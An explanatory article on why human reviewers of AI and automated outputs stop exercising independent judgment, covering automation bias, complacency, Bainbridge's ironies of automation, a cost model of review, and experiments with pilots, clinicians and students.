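# When Human Reviewers of AI Outputs Stop Exercising Independent Judgment

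## What counts as independent judgment when a person reviews AI output?

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system recommends, or is about to do, before it takes effect. Doctors check suggested diagnoses, loan officers check credit scores, and programmers check code that a model wrote. Legislators now rely on this practice. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes, refers to automation bias, one of the main ways such oversight fails. In the United States, some software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a medical device if it meets criteria that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to the law firm Haynes Boone's summary, *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, one criterion is that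 the software should enable a clinician to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on them.

Rules like these only work if the reviewer exercises independent judgment, which means assessing the case on evidence other than the AI's output and being able to disagree with that output. People who supervised autopilots and chemical plants had trouble doing this decades before anyone reviewed language model output, and most of the terms used to describe the problem come from research on them.

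### Agreeing with and without checking

Suppose a hospital's software processes a patient's file and suggests pneumonia. One doctor examines the chest X-ray and blood results, works out what they indicate, agrees that it is pneumonia and clicks "accept". A colleague with a similar patient reads the suggestion, thinks it plausible for someone coughing in January and clicks "accept". Both files record the same diagnosis and the same click, and if the software is right, both patients get the same treatment. If the software is wrong, the doctor who examined the evidence has a chance of noticing, while the colleague has almost none.

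The doctor with the X-ray was practicing verification, which means consulting the evidence needed to confirm or refute an output before accepting it. Verification takes time, and some uses of AI leave very little. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA holds that software for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review at all, though the agency has not settled which decisions count as time-critical.

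A reviewer also has to be free to disagree. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools were particularly reliable at predicting behavior. They preferred to use the tools anyway because this reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. A judge in that position may have formed a good opinion of the case, but the ruling doesn't reflect it.

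Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It can cause errors of omission and commission. An omission error is failing to act on a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a pilot using autopilot misses a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter reading doesn't match the flight plan. A commission error is following a system's incorrect recommendation despite available evidence against it, as when pilots follow a faulty automated checklist and shut down a healthy engine.

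Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than the task requires, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. The term comes from monitoring work, where people often watch a machine that runs by itself and gives no advice. In practice, complacency is hard to separate from automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They treat the two as overlapping and report both in experts as well as novices.

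Over-reliance and under-reliance describe a reviewer's actions: accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or rejecting it when it is right. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called these "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. Later researchers documented algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes discount its advice even when it demonstrably outperforms them.

Over-reliance need not involve any bias. A doctor who checks everything in the file and accepts a wrong diagnosis because nothing there contradicts it has been unlucky. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that automation bias requires contrary evidence within reach, meaning information that someone with the expertise of the role could recognize as contradictory with optimal effort. Information that is technically available but unreasonably hard to get does not count. They apply this to Lavender, a system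 that the Israeli military used in Gaza to produce lists of potential targets. Analysts reportedly approved its outputs after as little as a few seconds each. To the extent that the analysts had no time to verify anything, Jovchevski and colleagues attribute the resulting deaths to wrongful use of the system and not to automation bias. This implies that training in vigilance cannot help a reviewer who has only a few seconds per case, which seems right.

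### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias by how the reviewer handled contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, people follow a cue (or the absence of one) without consulting readily accessible evidence against it. In strong automation bias, they follow it despite knowing of that evidence. If the patient in the earlier example had heart failure, the colleague who never opened the X-ray would show the weak form. A doctor who opened it, thought it looked like heart failure and signed off on pneumonia anyway would show the strong form. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as a kind of negligence and call the strong form deference, meaning that the operator treats the system's judgment as more authoritative than their own simply because of where it comes from. Getting people to look at the evidence would therefore help only with the weak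 form.

Their example of the weak form is an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students used a simulated electronic prescribing system. In simple scenarios, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice. The students made the commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that could have verified the advice.

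A study by Rosbach and colleagues illustrates the strong form. They had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples, with and without AI. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own assessment for a conflicting AI recommendation. This improved the result in 29 cases and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in the other 38.

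Those 38 cases may not be bias, because the experiment did not control for how confident the experts were. An unsure pathologist who defers to a system with a good track record may be acting rationally. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do, regardless of the user's self-confidence. They give the counterexample of a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy. An AI scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent gig workers, but defers to it because it has generally been accurate. If the decision turns out wrong, it looks biased however unsure the officer was.

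This reply works for the loan officer, who had a specific reason to distrust the system on this applicant. It works less well for the pathologists. Anyone who defers to an imperfect system will sometimes do worse as a result, so a bad outcome does not by itself show too much trust. Doing worse more often than better could show it, but 38 against 29 is weak evidence of that, because a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in three. The split also depends on how often the AI was wrong.

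Better evidence comes from another experiment that they cite, a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues. Participants first judged whether another player would cooperate and then received advice. Among those who thought the other player very likely to opt out, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did so when advice labeled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice labeled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. Those who followed the AI-labeled advice had a clear opinion of their own and dropped it, though a laboratory game is very different from work in a hospital.

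A reviewer can check all the relevant evidence and still accept a wrong answer. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Each reading stayed hidden until a student clicked on it, so the researchers knew which readings each student had opened. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 students followed it. Seven of them had not opened all the readings needed to check the diagnosis, but the other 11 had, and those readings clearly contradicted it.

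Students who caught the error slowed down sharply when a reading did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. This suggests that they looked at the reading without taking it in, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". The researchers did not think the first experiment settled the matter, so in a second they stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked students what they had seen. They concluded that commission errors can come from skipped checks, discounted evidence, or checks done without attention. A record that the doctor opened the X-ray therefore would not prove that the doctor judged it.

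### Bainbridge's argument

The discussion so far has considered a reviewer judging one case at a single moment. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the job's effects over time on the person who holds it. The paper is about process industries such as chemical plants, with some examples from flight decks.

The argument begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. The job is then mostly to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

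Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly in a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Someone who has spent years watching a machine do this may have become inexperienced again. Worse, operators usually have to take over when something is wrong with the plant, so they need to be more skilled than average.

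Knowledge also deteriorates without practice. People learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and they do not retain classroom teaching unless they practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A similar concern applies to a junior doctor who has never read an X-ray without an AI suggestion beside it.

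Judgment also depends on knowing the current situation. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who has only been monitoring lacks that feel and has to act on minimal information in a fast emergency.

The remaining task is monitoring, but people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Designers therefore give the job to alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

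The computer is there because it does the job better than the operator, who must now check that it does the job well. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster and weigh more factors than a person can, so no human can check in real time that it followed its rules. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and if human judgment was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule it. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". The most successful systems may also need the greatest investment in operator training, because they rarely need intervention and so give operators little practice.

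The argument in *Ironies of Automation* may apply less to a doctor reviewing a diagnosis than to an operator monitoring a chemical process. The short paper reasons from earlier studies and reports no experiment of its own. Its strongest claim, that the human monitor has an impossible task, depends on the monitor having to check decisions in real time. A chemical process keeps changing while the operator thinks, but an X-ray does not, and Bainbridge granted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Some outputs are also much easier to check than to produce.

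Checking a computer's decisions has become harder in one respect. Bainbridge suggested that if people must monitor the details of those decisions, the computer should use methods and a speed they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. This was reasonable when engineers wrote the rules. A neural network learns from data and has no such rules to trace, so the reviewer has to go back to the case itself, using the skills that erode with disuse.

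### What a review is worth

Whether a review is worth having depends on how often the reviewer fixes the AI's mistakes and how often the reviewer spoils its correct answers. Say the AI handles N cases and gets a share e of them wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects. The wrongful override rate, f, is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer changes to something wrong. Then:

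wrong outcomes = N·e·(1 − c) + N·(1 − e)·f

The left-hand term is the number of AI mistakes the reviewer misses, and the right-hand term is the number the reviewer adds. With 1,000 cases, an error rate of 5% and a wrongful override rate of 1%, the AI makes 50 mistakes. A reviewer who catches 80% of them misses 10 and adds 9.5, for a total of 19.5. At a catch rate of 30%, the total is 44.5, so many paid hours of review reduce the number of mistakes by only 5.5. The table adds two worse cases, all with f at 1%.

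| AI error rate | Catch rate | AI errors missed | Errors added | Total wrong | Total without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10 | 9.5 | 19.5 | 50 |
| 5% | 30% | 35 | 9.5 | 44.5 | 50 |
| 5% | 10% | 45 | 9.5 | 54.5 | 50 |
| 1% | 80% | 2 | 9.9 | 11.9 | 10 |

Review reduces errors only when e·c is greater than (1 − e)·f, where e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors the reviewer catches, and f is the share of its correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overrides. If f is 1%, the reviewer must catch more than 19% of errors when the AI's error rate is 5%, and more than 99% when it is 1%. A reviewer who was very useful with the older system therefore does slight harm with the better one, unless wrongful overrides also fall. The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, so a hospital where missed cancers are far worse than unnecessary tests would need to weight them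 differently.

A reviewer's overall record is a misleading measure of their judgment, because correct outputs far outnumber the cases in which good and poor reviewers differ. In the 5% example, final decisions are right 98% of the time with the good reviewer and almost 96% of the time with the poor one. Agreement with the AI is even more misleading: the good reviewer accepts about 95% of outputs, the poor one nearly 98%, and someone who never checks accepts 100%. So c has to be measured on cases where the AI is wrong, which takes deliberate work, such as planting known errors. f has to be measured too, because a reviewer who changes every output might also catch every mistake.

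An organization also can't work out c from how well its reviewers do unaided. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modeled radiologists who read mammograms with software that marks suspicious features. Their equation has the same structure as the one above, with one failure rate for readers when the software succeeds and another for when it fails. They point out that a person given wrong advice won't necessarily perform the same as a person given none. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalyzed the readings of 180 mammograms by 50 professionals, with and without computer support, and warned that computer aids can make decisions worse in ways that common assessment methods may miss.

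How many of the software's misses a reader catches also depends on the mix of cases. In a made-up but realistic example, Strigini and colleagues suppose that the software misses 7% of easy cancers and 41% of difficult ones, and that the reader finds 82% of the missed easy cancers and 10% of the missed difficult ones. In a trial with 20% difficult cases, the reader would catch 39% of the cancers the software misses. In a clinic with 10% difficult cases, the same reader with the same skill would catch 54%.

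Finally, the catch rate c may change when the AI does. Strigini and colleagues suggest that readers might unconsciously become less attentive as software becomes more dependable. Suppose a new version halves the error rate from 5% to 2.5%, but reviewers relax and their catch rate falls from 80% to 30%. Wrong outcomes per 1,000 cases then rise from 19.5 to about 27. Strigini and colleagues add that this might not happen in cancer screening, because the software's misses there are so rare that readers may never notice the improvement and so may not change how they work.

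## Why do trained people accept wrong advice they could have checked?

In the space-capsule experiment by Manzey and colleagues, many students accepted a wrong diagnosis that most of them could probably have recognized as wrong. They had spent four and a half hours learning the system and passed a test on identifying its faults. The researchers warned them that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. Fourteen students then worked without the aid, and 13 of them diagnosed the critical fault correctly. The other 42 had an aid that got this fault wrong after 18 correct diagnoses in a row, and 18 of them followed it. The remaining 57% were right, but about nine in ten of the 42 would probably have been right without the aid.

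Psychologists have investigated several causes. A person may be paying attention to another task, may rely on the advice instead of searching for evidence, or may look directly at the evidence and not take it in. All three happen, and one person can show more than one of them in the same hour.

### Attention moves to other tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that people monitor automation less well than they could. Forty people worked on a flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They kept a moving target centered with a joystick, managed the fuel, and monitored system readings for malfunctions. An automated routine detected most malfunctions, and participants had to step in when it missed one. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either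 a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

Participants whose routine had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, while those whose routine varied in reliability detected 82%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants who only had to monitor the routine detected nearly all the failures, whether or not its reliability varied.

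The result from the second experiment is the more informative one. It shows that the failures were easy to see for someone who was watching, so the people who missed two-thirds of them were mostly not watching. They had two other jobs that no machine was doing for them, and they apparently took the attention for those jobs from the one that a machine was covering. It also counts against explaining complacency as a general attitude to machines, since an attitude should have affected people with one task as well as people with three. (The failures in this experiment came fairly often. Watching for something that almost never happens is a different problem.)

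Metzger and Parasuraman later recorded the eye movements of professional air traffic controllers doing a version of their own job, because detection rates don't show where people look. The controllers used an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft, and it once failed to flag one. Controllers who missed this conflict had looked at the radar less often than they did when working without the aid. This fits the idea that attention moves elsewhere.

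### Advice takes the place of a search

In the experiments above, the machine failed by staying silent. A wrong recommendation gives people something to act on, which seems to make them less likely to look for other evidence.

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, tested pilots in a simulated emergency where they had to decide which of two damaged engines to shut down. The automated system pointed to one engine and the ordinary instruments pointed to the other. The situation was evidently confusing with either type of checklist, but 75% of pilots with an electronic checklist followed the wrong recommendation, compared with 25% of those with a paper one.

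*Automation Bias*, a later study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested professional pilots from "glass cockpits", where computer displays have replaced most dials, in simulated flights with several automation failures, including a false engine-fire alert. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the pilots had been reminded of five other signs of an engine fire. None of those signs accompanied the alert, but all the pilots shut the engine down anyway.

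A pilot who shuts down the engine first and investigates later may be making a reasonable bet, because an airliner can fly on its remaining engine, while an uncontrolled fire may destroy the plane. But Mosier and colleagues found that many pilots, when describing their decisions afterwards, "remembered" confirming signs that had never been there, which is harder to excuse. A pilot who knowingly gambled on an unconfirmed alert would not need such a memory. The finding also means that asking reviewers whether they checked the evidence is a poor way to find out, even if they answer honestly.

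The engine-fire study had no group of pilots flying without automation, so it could not show how many errors the automation caused. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that could measure this, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. In it, 80 students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They tracked a target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into a red zone. Half also had an automated aid that prompted them when they needed to act.

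Over 100 events, the aid gave a correct prompt on 88, no prompt on six, and a wrong instruction on six. The researchers told participants that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate. All of this information was on the same screen.

Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). Participants with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong instructions. All but one followed at least one, and 23% followed all six.

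Overall, however, the aid improved performance. Skitka's averages break down as follows, with the figure for wrong instructions in the group without the aid worked out by subtraction:

| Type of event | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
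| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Someone who ignored the gauges and followed every prompt perfectly would have scored 88. People who could see both the gauges and the prompts scored 88.7, which was much better than people without an aid but almost no better than following the prompts alone.

### Not looking, or looking and disagreeing

The students who followed wrong instructions may have shown the weak form of automation bias (not looking) or the strong form (looking and deferring). Skitka tried to separate these by removing the need to look. In a written scenario, 70 students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke while flying an aircraft. The computer indicated a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario that varied the stated reliability of the computer,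 the stated reliability of the gauges, and the distance to the nearest airport.

Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group had no preference for the computer. They generally chose whichever source was more reliable, even when the nearest airport was far away. A similar scenario about an overheating car, with 69 other students, gave an average of −0.01. Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulations had probably acted without looking at the gauges, rather than weighing them and dismissing them.

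This is decent evidence that people have no built-in preference for computers over gauges. It is weaker evidence about how a busy person handles a contradictory reading, because the students had exact reliability figures in front of them and nothing else to do. The average also hides a split in the aircraft scenario, where one group leaned mildly towards the computer and another towards the gauges.

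A failure to search does not easily explain the results of an experiment on aircraft icing by Sarter and Schroeder (2001). As Manzey and colleagues describe it, pilots had an aid to help them deal with ice on the wings or tail. Accurate information from the aid improved their decisions, but inaccurate information made their decisions worse than they were without the aid, mainly because the pilots followed its recommendation even though the way the aircraft felt contradicted it. Pilots can feel an aircraft shake without looking for information, so these pilots either discounted what they felt or failed to register it.

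Skitka also pointed out that participants may have made commission errors because they preferred to act, rather than because they particularly trusted automation. In the flight simulations, the aid's instruction was always to do something, while the gauges usually implied doing nothing or doing something else. This objection applies less to the space-capsule experiments, because a fault really had occurred and every student had to order some repair, whether or not they followed the aid.

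### Looking without taking it in

Complacent operators can miss automation failures even when they are looking at the relevant display. Duley and colleagues (1997) superimposed the automated monitoring display on the display for a manual task, so that anyone looking at one was also looking at the other. Participants still monitored the automation poorly. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) found something similar with pilots in a simulator, who looked at the indicator showing the automation's mode and then made errors that the indicator should have prevented.

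The best evidence on following a wrong diagnosis, which neither of those experiments involved, comes from the second space-capsule experiment by Manzey and colleagues. At the end of the session, the aid gave 88 students a wrong diagnosis. The researchers then asked each student which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which readings the student had checked, and how the critical readings related to each other, and compared the answers with a log of the student's mouse clicks.

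Eleven students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings needed to test it. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid had been right, when it was much lower. Only one of the 11 knew about all the contradictory evidence and still followed the aid, and he couldn't give a clear reason.

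The mistake about nitrogen flow resembles the pilots' memory of signs of a fire, because in both cases people reported what they would have seen if the machine's output had been correct. A student who expected a standard reading could easily glance at the number, feel that the check was complete and move on.

Recall is an imperfect test of this. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked, which suggests that the readings were easy to remember for anyone who had paid attention. But those 77 had noticed a contradiction, and surprising readings are easier to remember. The group that followed the aid had only four students, and some of them may have taken in the readings but forgotten them within seconds. The first experiment makes the explanation more convincing, because the students who missed the error there never slowed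 down.

It is unclear how common inattentive checking is compared with skipped checking. In two earlier experiments by Bahner and colleagues, which used much the same simulator, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked properly, and few participants who opened all the evidence made the error. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, by contrast, most of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the evidence. Forcing people to open the evidence might therefore prevent most errors in one setting and fewer than half in another.

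### Parasuraman and Manzey's account

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* explains the overlap between complacency and automation bias by attention. Both begin when a person attends less to the information behind the automation. How much less depends on the person, the system (for instance, its reliability and consistency) and the situation, especially how much other work competes for attention. The person then skips some of the evidence or looks at it without thinking about it. Whether this leads to an omission or a commission error depends on how the machine fails.

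The machine is usually right, so a person who checks less saves effort without anything bad happening, and may check a little less next time. Manzey and colleagues compare this feedback loop to "learned carelessness". When the person does notice a failure, a second loop leads them to check more, and the researchers expected this loop to be the stronger of the two.

Their second experiment supports the second loop better than the first. Some students met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Their rating of the aid dropped sharply, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for that one failure. They also checked more of the evidence for the rest of the session than students who had seen no failure. (Whether to use this in training is a separate matter.)

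If the first loop is right, a longer run of correct advice should lead to more commission errors. Among students with no earlier experience of failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, but only three of 22 did so after 20. This is the opposite of the predicted pattern, although the groups are too small to support a firm conclusion. Students also didn't open fewer of the necessary readings as the session went on. The experiments therefore don't show carelessness building up, but Manzey and colleagues note that a laboratory compresses into hours what may take months or years at work, so it could still build up slowly in a real job.

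Attitudes may not be needed to explain some of these effects. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) presents a computer model of human performance, based on neural network principles, that accounts for the basic complacency effect, the difference between constant and varying reliability, the effect of task complexity, and the effect of occasionally returning manual control to operators. This suggests that ordinary learning could produce something that looks like complacency, even in a system with no opinion of the machine. It doesn't prove that this happens in people, because a model can match human results without working the way people do.

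### Saving effort

One common explanation for why attention moves away from the evidence is that people rely on automation to save effort. Jovchevski and colleagues call this the "cognitive heuristic" account.

The space-capsule data give this explanation some support. The students checked 97.6% of the necessary evidence when a diagnosis took two readings to verify, 93.1% when it took three or four, and 91.1% when they also had to adjust the system and watch what happened. These differences are in the expected direction, but they are small next to a 43% rate of commission errors. The students also saved effort quite sensibly, opening fewer of the useful but nonessential readings over the session while continuing to open the essential ones.

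Relying on the aid should also leave people with more attention for other things. This apparently happened in the space-capsule experiment, where students with an aid reported less workload and got better at remembering to log carbon dioxide levels. But in Skitka's experiment, participants with the aid found the task just as hard as those without it, reported trying just as hard, and were not significantly better at tracking the target. If they had been neglecting the gauges to concentrate on tracking, their tracking should have improved. Tracking may have been too difficult to improve with a little extra attention, but the result doesn't fit well with the idea that people simply shift their attention to where it is more useful.

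Saving effort explains why people skip checks better than it explains why they check inattentively. A student who opens every reading has already spent the time and made the clicks, so the only effort left to save is the thinking, though that is admittedly the hardest part.

### Trust

There is surprisingly weak evidence that reviewers accept wrong advice because they trust the machine too much, at least when trust means what people say about a system. Too much trust is probably the explanation most people would give first.

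Participants in Skitka's experiment underestimated the aid's accuracy, yet they followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. When the aid gave an instruction, it was correct 94% of the time, but participants estimated 82%. It announced 94% of events, but they estimated 81%. Overestimating the aid's accuracy therefore does not explain their errors.

Perceived reliability could still explain why some people made more errors than others. In Skitka's table of correlations, participants who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44), as one would expect if distrust leads to checking. But Skitka's text states, of the same results, that participants who considered the aid most reliable were the least likely to make errors. The table and the text can't both be right, so this experiment is poor support for either view.

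The belief that the aid made responses more accurate predicted errors more clearly. Participants who held it made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.59. The belief was true, since the aid raised the average score by five points, but people can be right that a system helps them overall and still follow it when it is wrong.

The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues measured both trust and checking. Students rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale, in a question placed among 17 others to make its purpose less obvious. Among students who saw the aid fail early, trust fell and then slowly recovered as the aid gave correct diagnoses. They opened 97.4% of the necessary readings on average, against 92.0% for students who had seen no failure, and stayed near that level as their trust returned. A manager who surveyed their trust late in the session might have worried, wrongly,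 that they were becoming complacent.

Trust may still matter. After a failure, people trusted the machine less and checked it more, and the two changes may well have a common cause. The trust ratings were also a crude measure, and people may act as if they trust a machine even when they wouldn't say so on a questionnaire. But if trust just means relying on the machine without checking, it can't explain why people fail to check.

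### Shared responsibility

People often put in less effort when others share the task, which psychologists call social loafing. An automated aid might have the same effect if people treat it as a colleague whose job is to keep watch.

Of the beliefs Skitka measured, the belief that the aid allowed participants to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map had the strongest link with errors. Participants' ratings of this belief correlated at 0.44 with omission errors and 0.66 with commission errors. A correlation of 0.66 is high for a questionnaire answered by about 40 people.

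Participants answered after the flights, which weakens this evidence. Someone who had just spent an hour following the aid's every suggestion would find it hard to deny having handed over responsibility, so the answer may describe the behavior rather than its cause. The study of professional pilots by Mosier and colleagues has a similar ambiguity. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Perhaps careful pilots both check more and feel more accountable, or perhaps the study's way of imposing accountability was too mild to change how anyone felt.

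### Is it a mistake to check rarely?

All these explanations assume that people check less than they should. Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that much of the research had not shown this. An operator with several displays can look at only one at a time, and it makes sense to look least at the one that seldom goes wrong. Even an operator who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs, and it is unfair to call them complacent for missing it.

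They argued that calling someone complacent requires a standard for how often that person should check. In their terms, checking less often than that is complacent, checking more often is too skeptical, and checking about the right amount is "eutactic".

A simple version of such a standard compares the cost of a check with what it can be expected to save. Suppose that an output is wrong with probability e, that a check reveals the error with probability q, that an undetected error costs L, and that the check itself costs k. Checking is worthwhile when:

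e·q·L > k

Suppose an undetected error takes an hour to fix, and a 30-second check finds 90% of errors. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, each check saves an average of 162 seconds, so checking is worthwhile. At an error rate of 0.1%, a check saves only about three seconds, less than the time it takes. Checking breaks even at an error rate of a little under 1%.

This makes the objection strong in some cases, but L has to include everyone's losses. A doctor who skips a 30-second check saves their own time and risks the patient's health, so a rate of checking that suits the doctor may be far too low for the patient. The argument also can't excuse opening all the evidence and taking none of it in. A person who does this spends all of k and reduces q to almost nothing, so it would be more rational either to examine the evidence properly or to skip the check.

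The objection also doesn't fit the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues very well. Their constant-reliability condition included people whose routine was constantly unreliable. If participants had adjusted their monitoring to how often the routine failed, these people should have watched it closely. But participants were much worse at detecting failures when reliability was constant than when it varied, and the researchers attributed this to the constancy.

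Bahner and colleagues answered the objection by building a standard into their experiments, which Manzey and colleagues also used. For every fault, they worked out which readings a person would have to open to confirm or refute the diagnosis, then recorded the share each student opened before ordering a repair. Students with an aid opened 93.5% of these readings on average, only slightly short of the standard, yet 43% of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis.

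The measure's standard is complete verification every time, which Moray and Inagaki argued may not be worth the effort. The standard is fair for these students because the researchers had told them to check each diagnosis. It would be less fair to a doctor or loan officer whose employer asks for careful review but also sets a quota that leaves no time for it.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* comes closer to meeting the objection. The model assigns penalties to different ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and calculates which has the lowest. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, it showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but became more efficient over time. If they had been growing complacent, their monitoring should have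 moved away from the optimum.

In this model, the best strategy didn't depend on how reliable the automation was. This contradicts the inequality above, in which reliability matters a great deal, and shows how much the conclusion depends on which downsides a modeler includes. So a missed error doesn't prove on its own that a reviewer was careless. To show carelessness, an organization would need to know what the reviewer looked at, how long a proper check takes, and how much harm an undetected error does.

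## Does more automation leave the operator less aware of what is happening?

A reviewer who wants to check an output may still miss an error, because recognizing it takes some knowledge of the case. The plant operators Bainbridge described came to work early to get a feel for the process, and people who only monitored it lacked that feel. Researchers later called this kind of knowledge "situation awareness" and found ways to measure it. They still disagree about whether automation reduces it.

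The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant facts, such as a hospital patient's rising temperature and falling blood pressure. Comprehension is knowing what the facts mean together, perhaps that an infection has reached the blood. Projection is knowing what is likely to follow, such as the patient needing intensive care by tonight. A nurse who doesn't notice the falling blood pressure will probably get the other two levels wrong.

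Researchers can measure awareness by freezing a simulation at a random moment and asking the operator about its current state. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) did this three times per trial, with questions on all three levels of awareness. This avoids relying on what people remember after a session, which can be wrong, as when the pilots in the engine-fire study remembered signs that had never appeared. But freezing a realistic simulation disrupts the work. Some researchers also think it tests the wrong thing, since an operator may not have memorized a pressure reading but may know exactly which screen shows it.

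Researchers also disagree about how well awareness predicts performance. Bakdash and colleagues concluded that the two are not closely related. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) disputes this, citing Endsley's meta-analysis of 243 studies, in which 89% of the studies with objective measures found that awareness predicted performance. The average correlation was 0.46, so awareness accounted for about a fifth of the variation in performance.

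### Out of the loop

An operator is "out of the loop" when a machine has taken over direct control and the operator only watches it or approves what it does. Kaber and Endsley list four consequences: operators fail to notice changes, trust the machine too much, lose awareness of the system's state, and lose their manual skills. One of their examples is a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine. The pilot did not know the engine was failing until the autopilot failed, and the jet fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control near the ocean surface.

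Kaber and Endsley also describe a "passive information processor", a role that closely resembles reviewing AI output. This person observes what a computer or another operator does, tries to understand it, and accepts or rejects it. The person scans the same information as someone in control but does no planning or deciding. Kaber and Endsley argue that people who don't take part in a process understand it less well, and so perform badly when they have to intervene.

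Endsley and Kiris tested this idea in 1995 with a navigation task. An expert system (a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise) helped with the decisions to varying degrees and then failed, leaving participants to decide for themselves. Low awareness was associated with slow decisions after the failure, and participants lost less awareness when they had kept more control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the lost awareness was the shift from working something out to passively receiving it.

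### From highlighting evidence to acting on it

"More automation" can mean several things. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 that automation can take over any of four stages of a person's work. The hospital software from the earlier pneumonia example could do so as follows:

| Stage | What the software does | What the doctor still does |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Highlights abnormal blood results and a shadow on the X-ray | Interprets them, chooses a treatment and orders it |
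| Analyzing information | Gives pneumonia as the probable diagnosis | Chooses a treatment and orders it |
| Choosing an action | Recommends an antibiotic | Accepts or rejects it, and places the order |
| Carrying out the action | Orders the antibiotic | Watches, and steps in if something is wrong |

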